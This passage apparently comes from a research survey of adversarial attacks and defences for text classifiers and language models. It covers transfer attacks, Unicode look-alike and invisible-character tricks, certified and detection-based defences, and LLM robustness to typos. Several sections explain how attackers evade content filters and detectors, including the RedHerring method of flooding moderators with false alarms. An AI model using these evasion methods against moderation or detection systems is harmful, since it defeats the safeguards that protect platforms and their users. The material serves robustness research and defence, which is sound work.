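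They suggest that BERT-family models resist transferred attacks because their predictions depend on more of the words. In a headline that began "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings", most of the other models relied mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", and replacing "Storage" with "depot" was the most damaging change for most of them. However, *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes phrases made for an LSTM that also lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on film reviews by 14% to 51% when added to the text.

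Attacking several source models at once improved transfer. Yuan and colleagues averaged the models' scores, so that a change had to work on the group as a whole. They used a genetic algorithm to choose models that complemented each other. Adding models helped less once a group had more than six. In some cases, transfer from a group exceeded the base rate, so a varied group can be a better substitute for the target than a retrained copy of it.

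They then derived a list of replacement rules from a group of six. For every synonym swap in the training texts, they calculated the average change in the group's scores and kept the most harmful swaps for each label. An attacker can apply these rules to up to 30% of the words in a new text without querying the target.

| Targets | Rules | Greedy attack | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, all 63 models | 69.0% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
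| AG's News, BERT | 33.0% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| MR, all 63 models | 87.7% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| MR, BERT | 58.3% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

The greedy and genetic attacks used about 100 to 500 queries per text. In an article about a space agency's budget, the rules changed "cut" to "contract", and that change fooled all 63 models.

Some of the rules point to accidents in the training data. In the film reviews, "web" was associated only with positive labels and "network" only with negative ones, so replacing "web" with "network" makes a review look more negative to a model trained on them. All 63 models had the same training data, so they can all learn this accident, but a commercial service probably would not have been trained on the same reviews. Some rules also change the meaning, such as replacing "average" with "mediocre", and changing 30% of the words would alter six words in a typical MR sentence.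 The high success rates are therefore not entirely evidence of a shared weakness.

### Text that looks the same but has different codes

Some attacks work on many systems even when their learned weights are not similar. Computers store text using Unicode, a standard that gives every character its own numeric code. A language model receives these codes rather than the shapes people see on the screen. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) changed the codes while leaving the visible text the same or almost the same.

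| Kind of change | How it works |
|---|---|
| Invisible characters | insert characters that have no width on the screen |
| Look-alikes (homoglyphs) | replace a letter with a similar one, such as a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one |
| Reorderings | store the letters in another order and add control codes that display them correctly |
| Deletions | insert a character followed by a backspace, so that neither appears |

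When Boucher and colleagues replaced a Latin "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter that looks like it, Google Translate's Russian output changed from "PayPal" to the word for "father". In another example, an English sentence on screen told the reader to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits were 4321, and the French translation gave 4321.

The tests covered five open models, including Facebook's English-to-French translator and IBM's detector of abusive comments, and three commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translator and Google's Perspective, which rates comments for abuse. An evolutionary search chose the positions of up to five changes, using only the systems' output. All eight systems were vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change.

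Look-alike characters, reorderings and deletions reduced the IBM detector's performance by up to 75%. On a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, targeted attacks produced the chosen label in up to 80.0% of cases, or 79.6% when the attacker saw only the label. About 33% would have counted as successes without any changes, because one of the three target labels was correct, so the attacks added about 47 percentage points.

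Boucher and colleagues found that examples made for Google Translate also worked on Microsoft's translator, and vice versa, but they tried only 20 sentences. This is probably a different kind of transfer from the one in the imitation study. An attack developed on a copy of a translator works on the original service when both have learned similar associations between words, whereas a Cyrillic "a" can work on any system that fails to recognise it as a substitute for the Latin letter. Boucher and colleagues also observed that invisible characters usually did harm even in arbitrary positions, so a comparison with random insertions would be particularly important here.

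Many models have this weakness, but not all. Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's detector or on the models for emotions and names, perhaps because the tokenisers ignored these characters. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a similar attack that uses 24 zero-width characters, and traces the technique to a 2018 phishing campaign that hid malicious links from Microsoft's Office 365 filters.

### Repairing the input

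A service can undo many of these changes before the text reaches the model, without retraining anything. This input normalisation has a step for each kind of change:

- Remove invisible characters. Some languages need them, however, and Persian uses one to separate parts of words.
- Put the stored letters in the order in which they appear on the screen.
- Carry out the backspaces, so that the deleted characters disappear from the stored text as well.
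- Replace look-alikes with the usual letters. This is the hardest step because Unicode has more than 140,000 characters.

Unicode's standard normalisation forms do not remove look-alikes. *Data interference* (2025) explains that they convert between equivalent ways of writing the same character, such as "é" as one code or as "e" plus an accent. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "a" are different characters, so a service needs a separate list of look-alikes, such as the one the Unicode Consortium publishes. The filter that sharply reduced AdvChar's success rate in the earlier tests used such a list. However, replacing every Cyrillic "a" would damage genuine Russian text.

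Boucher and colleagues also tried a more general defense. They turned the text into an image and read it back with character recognition software, so that the model received only what a person would see. On Facebook's translator, this stopped all the invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks and most of the look-alike attacks. But the software sometimes misread unaltered sentences, which lowered their BLEU score by 6.2%.

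A system can also treat the changes made by normalising a text as a sign of an attack. In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) built a detector of AI-written text that compares each text with its normalised version and uses the size of the difference as evidence. When set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of human-written texts, it caught 82.6% of AI-written texts under the most difficult attacks they tested, such as paraphrasing, compared with 48.8% for a detector with adversarial training.

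Testing for these weaknesses is now fairly easy. TextAttack and garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, both include the attacks from *Bad Characters*.

### Recent models

Look-alike characters still work on older classifiers that lack normalisation. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a test on a RoBERTa detector of AI-written text that originally caught every sample. Replacing 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of samples through, and replacing 20% let 41% through. Replacing 30% did not increase that share.

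Large language models are harder to confuse this way. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, found that many still performed well when a text contained several times more invisible characters than visible ones. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular language models recognised many look-alike characters but not all. For example, Google's Gemini could not identify one version of the digit 7 that people read easily. An attacker can test look-alikes on a model and use one it does not recognise.

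Recent evidence on attacks that carry over from another model is less clear. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), examples made on much simpler models fooled language models about half the time, whether the source was a linear model (50.5%) or a more complex one built from decision trees (50.1%). However, the attacks altered measurements of network traffic, so these rates are weak evidence about changes of wording.

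In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) attacked three open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They applied BAE's word replacements and DeepWordBug's character edits to 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They aimed each attack at one model, but the other two usually lost about as much accuracy, and the average differences were rarely above 5 percentage points.

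This could mean that the attacks transferred almost perfectly, or that the edits made the questions harder for any reader. BAE's replacements can change a sentence's meaning, as its film review examples showed, and a changed question may no longer have the same correct answer. Testing random replacements of the same size, or asking people to answer the altered questions, would help to separate these explanations. Dubrovsky and colleagues were able to make the damage more selective by accepting only edits that fooled the target while the other two models still answered correctly. So at least some edits exploit a weakness of one model rather than simply spoiling the question.

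## Defences for single inputs

Input normalisation can turn a Cyrillic letter back into a Latin one, but it can't undo a change from "moving" to "poignant", because both are ordinary words. The classifier itself has to give the same answer for either. Training it on altered texts helps only partly, because a long text has too many possible versions to train on them all. If an attacker may replace each word with any of a few similar ones, the median film review in the IMDB dataset has 10³¹ versions.

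*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to check all the versions of a review at once. A successful check gives a certificate, a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the model's prediction on that text. The certificate rules out every attack within the set, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing.

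### Enclosing synonyms in a box

The method, interval bound propagation, comes from computer vision. For each number in a word's embedding, it finds the smallest and largest values among the word and its allowed synonyms. These ranges form a box that contains the embeddings of the word and all its allowed synonyms.

Suppose that "moving" may change to "touching" or "poignant", that each word has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that a single layer calculates the scores of the two classes:

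positive score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.1

negative score = −x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.3

| Word | x₁ | x₂ | Positive score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| touching | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| poignant | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Box | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.9 | −0.3 to 0.7 |

The last row uses only the ranges of x₁ and x₂, not the individual words. For the lowest positive score, the method takes the low end of a range where the weight is positive and the high end where it is negative:

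lowest positive score = 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8

highest negative score = −0.6 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.7

The positive class wins even in this worst case, so neither synonym can flip the label.

A failed check does not prove that an attack exists. Both worst cases above occur at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, a corner of the box where no word lies. If the constant in the negative score were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the score's highest value would be 0.9 and the check would fail, although the classifier would still label all three words correctly.

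In a real classifier, each word gets its own box, and the method carries the ranges from layer to layer. Where the network replaces negative numbers with zero, the method replaces any negative endpoint of the range with zero. Where an LSTM multiplies two values, the method multiplies their endpoints in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest products. A text of 100 words with two synonyms each has 3¹⁰⁰ versions but needs only 100 boxes. But as the ranges pass through the layers, they include more and more values that no version of the text could produce.

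### Training for the proof

With an ordinary network, the final ranges are so wide that they prove almost nothing. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep them narrow:

training loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × highest possible loss within the boxes

where κ sets the weight of the worst case. They started with small boxes and gradually enlarged them. They also let the network adjust the word embeddings before drawing the boxes, which moves synonyms closer together. Without that adjustment, they could not certify more than 52.2% of the reviews they used for development.

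Each word could be replaced with one of up to eight neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. At test time, a language model removed replacements that made the sentence much less probable. The table gives results for 1,000 IMDB reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of all reviews that the model provably labels correctly in every allowed version.

| Model | Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
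|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional | with random synonym swaps | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional | certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | with random synonym swaps | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | certified | 64.7% | 63.0% |

A stronger attack might lower the convolutional network's accuracy on these reviews from 75.0%, but no attack that keeps to the allowed replacements can push it below 74.2%. The worst-case result is therefore uncertain for only eight reviews in 1,000.

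Certified training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews by 8 points, from 89% to 81%, but raised its accuracy on attacked reviews by about 67 points. If all mistakes are equally bad, it is the better choice when attackers alter more than 8 / (8 + 67) ≈ 11% of the texts. The loss was smaller on SNLI, the sentence-pair task, where a simpler model's accuracy fell from 83% to 79% and its certified accuracy reached 72.7%.

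Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as usual. But computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took only five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

Certified training also made the remaining failures easier to anticipate. Among the reviews on which the genetic attack succeeded, the certified network had originally been more than 70% confident in its prediction for only 14%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. A service using the certified network could therefore catch many of the vulnerable texts by sending its least confident predictions to a person.

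Some of the lost accuracy may come from the list of replacements. Jia and colleagues based it on Alzantot's genetic attack, and readers had rated that attack's altered texts poorly for preserving meaning. They did forbid an attacker to replace the same word repeatedly, since repeated replacement lets the meaning drift. But wherever the list still pairs words that differ in meaning, certified training discourages the model from using the difference.

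A cruder defence would give all linked synonyms a single shared embedding. Jia and colleagues calculated that chains of neighbours would merge 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A box avoids this because it contains only the direct neighbours of the word in the text.

### Training on mixtures of synonyms

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, tried to remove the empty corners of the box. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), considers only mixtures of the allowed words. A mixture of 50% "moving", 30% "touching" and 20% "poignant" lies at

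x₁ = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.86

x₂ = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.31

These mixtures fill the triangle between the three words, which excludes the corner at 0.6 and 0.5. During training, ASCC uses the gradient to find the most harmful mixture for each word, then trains the classifier to predict the same label as for the original text.

An attacker cannot type a mixture, so ASCC adds a penalty that pushes the mixture towards a single word. A convolutional network trained with the penalty at the chosen strength classified 75.7% of IMDB reviews correctly under PWWS, a greedy synonym attack, compared with 61.6% without the penalty.

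Dong and colleagues compared ASCC with certified training on the box.

| Model | Training | Unaltered text | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| LSTM | box | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| LSTM | ASCC | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| Convolutional | ordinary | 87.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| Convolutional | box | 81.0% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| Convolutional | ASCC | 81.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

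ASCC did better in every comparison, especially with the LSTM, but it gives no certificate of robustness. Its search for a bad mixture may miss a worse one, so its results apply only to the attacks tested.

The box-trained convolutional network's 69.5% accuracy under PWWS seems to contradict its certified accuracy of 74.2%. The likely explanation is that Dong and colleagues ran PWWS without the language-model filter, which allowed replacements the certificate did not cover.

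The word embeddings learned with ASCC also improve robustness on their own. When Dong and colleagues trained an LSTM normally with these embeddings, its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% with standard embeddings. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.5% to 84.1%. Much of the vulnerability therefore seems to lie in the embeddings rather than in the later layers.

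On BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews dropped from 92.2% to 77.5%.

### Voting on masked copies

The box and ASCC both need a list of replacements in advance. RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2021, assumes a limit on how many words an attacker changes but not on what the new words are. It makes many copies of a text, hides most of the words in each copy at random, and chooses the label the classifier gives most often across the copies.

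Suppose each copy shows 10 words of a 100-word text and the attacker replaces two words. The chance that a copy hides both is

90/100 × 89/99 ≈ 0.81

At most 19% of the votes can therefore change. If 75% of the votes were positive before the attack, at least 56% are still positive, whatever the two new words are. If only 65% were positive, the share could fall to 46%, which would no longer be a majority. The certificate is statistical because the classifier samples only some of the possible copies, so there is a small chance that the sample misrepresents the full vote.

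The protection weakens quickly as the attacker changes more words. TextFooler changed about 13 words in an average IMDB review. At the masking rate in this example, roughly 75% of the copies would show at least one of the changed words, so even a unanimous vote would give no certificate. This may be why RanMASK was only 22.0% accurate under TextFooler in a comparison from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025).

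### Growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud themselves limit how strongly a model can react to a change in its input. A growth bound matrix is a table of numbers in which the entry Mᵢⱼ is the fastest that output i can change as input j changes. If a synonym shifts the inputs by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, then

change in output i ≤ Mᵢ₁ × |δ₁| + Mᵢ₂ × |δ₂| + …

Suppose the limits on how strongly an output reacts to two inputs are 2 and 0.5. If the inputs shift by 0.1 and 0.4, the output can change by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If this bound holds for the scores of two classes, the shifts can't overturn a lead of more than 0.8, since at worst one score falls by 0.4 and the other rises by 0.4. Training adds the sum of all the limits to the loss, so the model learns to react less to shifts in its input.

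On IMDB, a convolutional network trained this way had an accuracy of 90.2% on unaltered reviews, 76.3% under PWWS and 76.6% under the genetic attack. Box training was about as robust, at 75.9% and 76.0%, but reached only 81.7% on unaltered reviews. The new method also cut the time an LSTM needed for each pass through the training data from almost five minutes to 25 seconds. It did less well on S4, a newer type of sequence model, which had an accuracy of 42.6% to 52.6% under three attacks.

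The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud call certified robust accuracy on IMDB is, in their detailed results, the LSTM's accuracy under PSO, a synonym attack. Their stated lead of 16.7 points over the box method is also the difference between two accuracies under PSO. Another attack might lower the accuracy further, so 84.3% isn't a certified figure. For an LSTM, the matrix covers only one step of reading, and a certificate for a whole review would have to combine the bounds for every word.

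They also compared defences for BERT under TextFooler. Text-CRS is a certified defence from 2024.

| Defence | Unaltered text | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| RanMASK | 93.2% | 22.0% |
| Text-CRS | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| Growth bound matrix | 92.1% | 90.6% |

ASCC's 19.4% is far below the 70.2% that Dong and colleagues measured under the genetic attack. TextFooler can choose from many more neighbours than the eight ASCC trains on, which probably explains much of the gap. The comparison is not exact, because the two versions of BERT also differed in ordinary accuracy.

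The growth bound method's loss of only 1.5 points is surprisingly small, since many of TextFooler's replacements change the meaning of a text. Perhaps the defended model's score changes too little to guide TextFooler's search. Running examples made against an ordinary BERT on the defended one would test this. If BERT only supplies the word vectors, as Bouri and Saoud describe for their LSTM and convolutional versions, the bound can't settle the question, because it covers the layers above BERT but not how BERT's output changes when a synonym replaces a word.

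The four defences cover different changes.

| Defence | Changes it addresses | Form of guarantee | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box training | any combination of listed synonyms | proof for each certified text | unlisted words, typos, insertions, deletions |
| ASCC | any combination of listed synonyms | none | no change has a guarantee |
| RanMASK | any replacement of a few words | statistical certificate | more replacements, insertions, deletions |
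| Growth bound matrix | limited shifts in word vectors | bound on the change in output | larger shifts, insertions, deletions |

Bouri and Saoud object to most certified defences because an attacker doesn't have to use the defender's list of synonyms. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, point out that defenders usually don't know which replacements an attack will use, so they propose a module that needs no list. For each sentence, the module finds the direction in which the word vectors vary most and removes that component. They hypothesise that the remaining vectors will spread more evenly and leave the model with fewer weak spots, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

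### Correcting or grouping misspellings

The word recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues placed in front of BERT takes in a whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so "moving" and "moivng" have the same representation. To correct other errors, it uses the remaining letters and the surrounding words.

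When the recogniser cannot identify a word, it can leave the word unchanged, replace it with a neutral word, or use a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary. Leaving words unchanged preserves rare names but gives an attacker more distinct inputs to try. The special role of the last letter also helps explain why Charmer succeeded much more often once it could change last letters.

Robust encodings, which Jones and colleagues proposed in 2020, group words that share possible misspellings and give the classifier only a code for each group, without trying to recover the intended word. If every allowed misspelling of "moving" leads to the same code, none of them can affect the prediction. If the misspellings lead to a few different codes, the defender can test all combinations of codes and obtain an exact certificate.

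The groups have to be large enough to include typos but small enough to keep words with different meanings apart. This is easier when the first letter is fixed. If it can change, "bad", "sad" and "mad" are all one edit apart, and grouping them would remove differences that a sentiment classifier needs. But groups designed for a fixed first letter offer no guarantee when it changes, as Charmer's success showed.

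Jia and colleagues think that boxes could in principle cover typos, but each word would have many more versions. A seven-letter word has 7 × 25 = 175 single-letter replacements, 7 deletions and up to 8 × 26 = 208 insertions, compared with eight synonyms. Adding or deleting a space also changes the number of words, so the boxes no longer match the words.

A more natural limit for typos is edit distance, the number of characters an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. For very small distances, a defender can test every possible version of the text. A text of 100 characters in a 26-letter alphabet has at most 5,226 versions at a distance of one edit, so running the classifier on all of them gives a certificate. Two edits allow roughly 14 million versions, too many to test for every incoming message.

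### Rewriting the text before classifying it

Defences against typos do little against synonyms, and vice versa. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a step that is meant to cover both and does not depend on the kind of attack. A large language model rewrites the incoming text several times, a classifier judges the original and all the rewrites, and the system averages the results.

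Suppose the classifier gives an altered hateful post a 0.30 probability of being harmful, and gives four rewrites of it 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. The average of the five is 0.70, so the system blocks the post. This works if the rewrites keep the post's meaning and the classifier judges most of them correctly. Chai and colleagues argue that both are likely, because an attacker needs the altered post to keep its message and has no reason to alter a post that the classifier would have missed anyway. However, if a text also misled the rewriting model, the rewrites would not keep its meaning. The method also requires several extra runs of a large model for every message.

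### Detecting altered text

A service can also leave the classifier unchanged and check inputs for signs of an attack. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to identify words that another model had replaced with plausible alternatives. A synonym attack leaves similar replacements in the text, such as "hoax battalion leiter" in place of "fraud squad chief".

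RTD-Guard works in four steps:

1. ELECTRA estimates for each token the probability that somebody has replaced it.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. The classifier scores the text with and without the masks.
4. The detector squares the change in the score of the originally predicted class and raises an alarm if the result is above 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

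In one example, an attack made the classifier label a sports article Science/Technology with 63% confidence. With the masks, it chose Sports with 98% confidence. The score for Science/Technology therefore fell from 0.63 to at most 0.02, and the squared difference, (0.63 − 0.02)² ≈ 0.37, is well above the threshold. In unaltered text, the most unexpected words tend to be names and rare terms, so masking them usually changes little.

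This is an advantage over GradMask, an earlier detector that uses gradients to mask the words most important to the prediction. In an unaltered review, those words often express the opinion, so masking several of them causes false alarms.

Zhu and colleagues tested the detectors on attacks against BERT. The table shows the share of altered IMDB reviews that each detector caught while flagging 10% of the unaltered ones.

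| Detector | TextFooler | BAE | What it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 98.5% | 98.0% | two queries to the classifier |
| WDR | 97.6% | 95.9% | about one query per word |
| GradMask | 95.7% | 92.3% | the classifier's gradients |
| FGWS | 84.6% | 62.1% | replacement of rare words with common synonyms |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 43.9% | 23.7% | how improbable GPT-2 finds the text |

RTD-Guard had the best results in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was the tightened version of TextFooler on IMDB, where RTD-Guard caught 96.3% and a detector with access to BERT's internal representations caught 98.7%. RTD-Guard processed 2,444 news articles in 35 seconds, while WDR took 384 seconds.

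A false alarm rate of 10% is a serious problem when attacks are rare. If attackers have altered 100 of 10,000 reviews, RTD-Guard would catch about 98 of them and also flag 990 of the 9,900 ordinary reviews. Only one alarm in eleven would be genuine. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

### Making the detector raise alarms

*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes an attacker who exploits a detector's alarms. The attacker alters a text so that the detector reports an attack while the classifier still labels it correctly. A moderator who checks the text finds nothing wrong. After many such cases, the moderators may stop trusting the detector, or the company may switch it off, and ordinary attacks can then get through.

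RedHerring needs the scores of both the classifier and the detector. Like TextFooler, it ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's scores. It uses the classifier for this because most detectors depend on the classifier's responses. Next to the most important word, it inserts a word suggested by BERT. If the insertion triggers the detector and leaves the label correct, the attack ends. If no suggestion does both, RedHerring keeps the one that moves the detector's score furthest and continues with the next word.

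The third detector, UAPAD, adds a fixed perturbation to the input and flags the input if the classifier's label changes. Rusert tested the attack on four datasets. The averages, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Detector | Fall in detection accuracy | Rise in classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WDR | 38.7 | 3.0 |
| FGWS | 62.3 | 7.8 |
| UAPAD | 39.0 | 7.7 |

In the worst case on IMDB, the share of reviews that FGWS left unflagged fell from 86.5% to 9.1%. A moderator would have 909 alarms to check per 1,000 reviews instead of 135.

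"Detection accuracy" has an odd meaning here, because every alarm counts as a mistake even though somebody has altered the text. The alarms are correct if the detector's task is defined literally, but they are useless to a moderator who wants to find misclassified texts. The figures measure the extra work these alarms create, not whether moderators lose trust in the detector.

Rusert proposes a check on the classifier's confidence as a first defence. The check needs no retraining and restores detection accuracy to as much as 80%. An attacker who knew of it could include the confidence score in the search.

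### Testing against an informed attacker

The attacks in the RTD-Guard test aimed only to fool BERT, and their search never consulted the detector. An attacker who knows that a detector D is in place has a harder goal:

f(X′) ≠ y and D(X′) = no alarm

ELECTRA is public, so this attacker can run it privately and reject any replacement it flags as suspicious. The attacker can also keep editing after the label flips, until masking the five most suspicious words no longer restores the correct label. Ordinary attacks stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the text close to the classifier's decision boundary, where RTD-Guard can easily reverse the change. The stronger attack would probably need more edits, and strict limits on changes in meaning might prevent it. RTD-Guard's detection rates of about 98% don't measure how often this attack would succeed.

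Repeated attempts alone can defeat a detector with a high catch rate. If each altered text had an independent 2% chance of passing, an attacker with 100 different versions would get at least one through with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. In practice the versions would resemble each other and the detector might catch them all for the same reason, so the true figure could be much lower. But an attacker who can query the detector could use its scores to search for a version that passes. RedHerring shows that a detector's scores can guide the opposite search, for text that triggers an alarm.

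A fair test of a defence attacks the whole deployed system. If a spelling corrector runs before the classifier, the attacker should choose edits by their effect after correction. If the system classifies randomly masked copies of the input and takes a vote, the attacker should average the scores over many copies, because a single score may change by chance. The test should also include adversarial examples built against an undefended model, in case the defence only hides the scores or gradients that guide an attack.

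Some defences cover only the attack they were designed for, a problem older than neural text classifiers. Jia and colleagues cite 2004 work on a spam filter that anticipated an attacker's best strategy but defended only against a fixed attacker who did not adapt to the improved filter. HotFlip's adversarial training had a similar gap, because the model was tested on a stronger attack than the one it was trained on.

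A certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows. An attacker with the box-trained network's full weights and the complete synonym list still cannot change the network's classification of a certified review by using that list. The attacker's best option is a change the list omits, so a test of a certified defence should also measure its accuracy on unlisted synonyms, typos and inserted words.

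## Large language models given typos and reworded input

A general-purpose language model's training data probably includes many typos from web pages, so ordinary typing errors should affect it less than a classifier trained for one task, whose training data may contain few misspellings. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (October 2025) tests this in 12 languages with MulTypo, a program that simulates human typing errors.

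### How MulTypo makes a typo

The user sets a typo rate. At 40%, a text of ten words gets four typos. MulTypo chooses a word for each one, favouring longer words:

chance of choosing a word = √(its length) / (sum of √length over all words)

When MulTypo adds typos to "Colorless green ideas smell furiously", each nine-letter word has a 24% chance of getting the first one, and each five-letter word has an 18% chance. After each typo, MulTypo halves the affected word's selection weight to spread the errors out.

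It then chooses a position in the word. It never changes the first letter, which typists rarely get wrong, and it favours later letters. In "ideas", the final "s" has a one in three chance of being chosen and the "d" one in six. Finally, it picks one of four errors.

| Error | Probability | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 28.25% | use the key to the left or right | ideas → ideaa |
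| Deletion | 28.25% | leave out a letter | Colorless → Coorless |
| Transposition | 28.25% | swap two neighbouring letters typed by different hands | furiously → furioulsy |
| Insertion | 15.25% | also hit a neighbouring key | green → greenm |

Which keys are neighbours depends on the language's keyboard layout. A slip to the right of "t" gives "y" on an English keyboard but "z" on a German one. MulTypo leaves numbers alone, whether written as digits or words, because changing them could change the correct answer.

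To check whether the errors looked human, the researchers showed 30 sentences to each of at least 15 people per language. Half the sentences contained MulTypo's errors, and the rest contained the same four kinds of error made without regard to keyboard layout. English readers found on average 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in all of the 12 languages except Arabic, where it scored 6.0 against 6.6. In Armenian, Bengali and Georgian, more than half of the judges were not fluent speakers, so the ratings for those languages are weaker evidence.

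Sentences with more typos looked less natural in every language, so the results at a 10% typo rate are more relevant to ordinary users than those at 70%.

### What the typos cost

The researchers tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, covering three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, with and without instruction tuning. They did not test the most capable models available.

Typos did little harm when a model only had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. At a 10% typo rate, the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models scored almost the same on this task, but fell from just over 50% to about 45% in reading comprehension. On school maths problems, they fell from about 40% to 27% at a 70% typo rate. A misread word can make every later step wrong. The researchers also limited maths answers to 200 tokens, so some models may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

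A harder test used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen3's accuracy again generally fell as typos increased, with the largest losses in Bengali and Russian.

The kind of typo also mattered. These are the maths scores of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi.

| Source of errors | 10% rate | 40% rate | 70% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
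| MulTypo | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% |
| Wikipedia's edit history | 53.3% | 36.2% | 16.4% |
| Random, ignoring the keyboard | 46.9% | 26.0% | 12.0% |

The researchers think models handle realistic typos better because their training data contained similar ones. But the Wikipedia errors also came from people and did far more damage than MulTypo's at the highest rate. Some of the Wikipedia errors replaced a word with one of a different meaning, which may explain part of the gap. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, which may make its maths test easier.

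Larger models seemed more robust because the researchers measured each loss as a share of the model's own score. Converting the losses to percentage points removes most of this apparent advantage. The table shows average scores across all tasks at a 10% typo rate.

| Family | Size | Score with typos | Loss as a share of original score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | small | 21.5 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
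| Gemma 3 | medium | 48.5 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 | large | 59.1 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| OLMo 2 | small | 16.3 | 9.5% | 1.7 |
| OLMo 2 | medium | 29.2 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| OLMo 2 | large | 36.8 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 | small | 27.9 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 | medium | 44.5 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 | large | 47.2 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

The large Gemma model lost about as many points as the small one, but it started from a much higher score. The small models' scores also could not fall as far, because they answered so few questions correctly to begin with.

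Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but often left the loss from typos as large as before, or larger. Adding up to three worked examples to the prompt also raised Gemma's and Qwen's scores. The gap between clean and misspelled questions hardly changed, even though the examples contained typos too and could have shown the models how to handle them.

Losses varied more by language. The table gives them in percentage points at a 10% rate, and a minus sign means the score rose.

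| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −1.1 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| French | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| German | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Greek | −0.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Arabic | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Hindi | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Bengali | 5.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Russian | 6.8 | 2.6 | 6.6 |

The researchers conclude that models are more robust in languages with plenty of training data and the Latin alphabet. Gemma's results fit this conclusion best. Qwen's performance fell more in English than in Russian, and the small losses in Greek may be partly because the Greek tests had no maths problems. Translation from English held up better than translation into English, probably because these models know English best and so cope better with typos in it.

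### Typos in short commands

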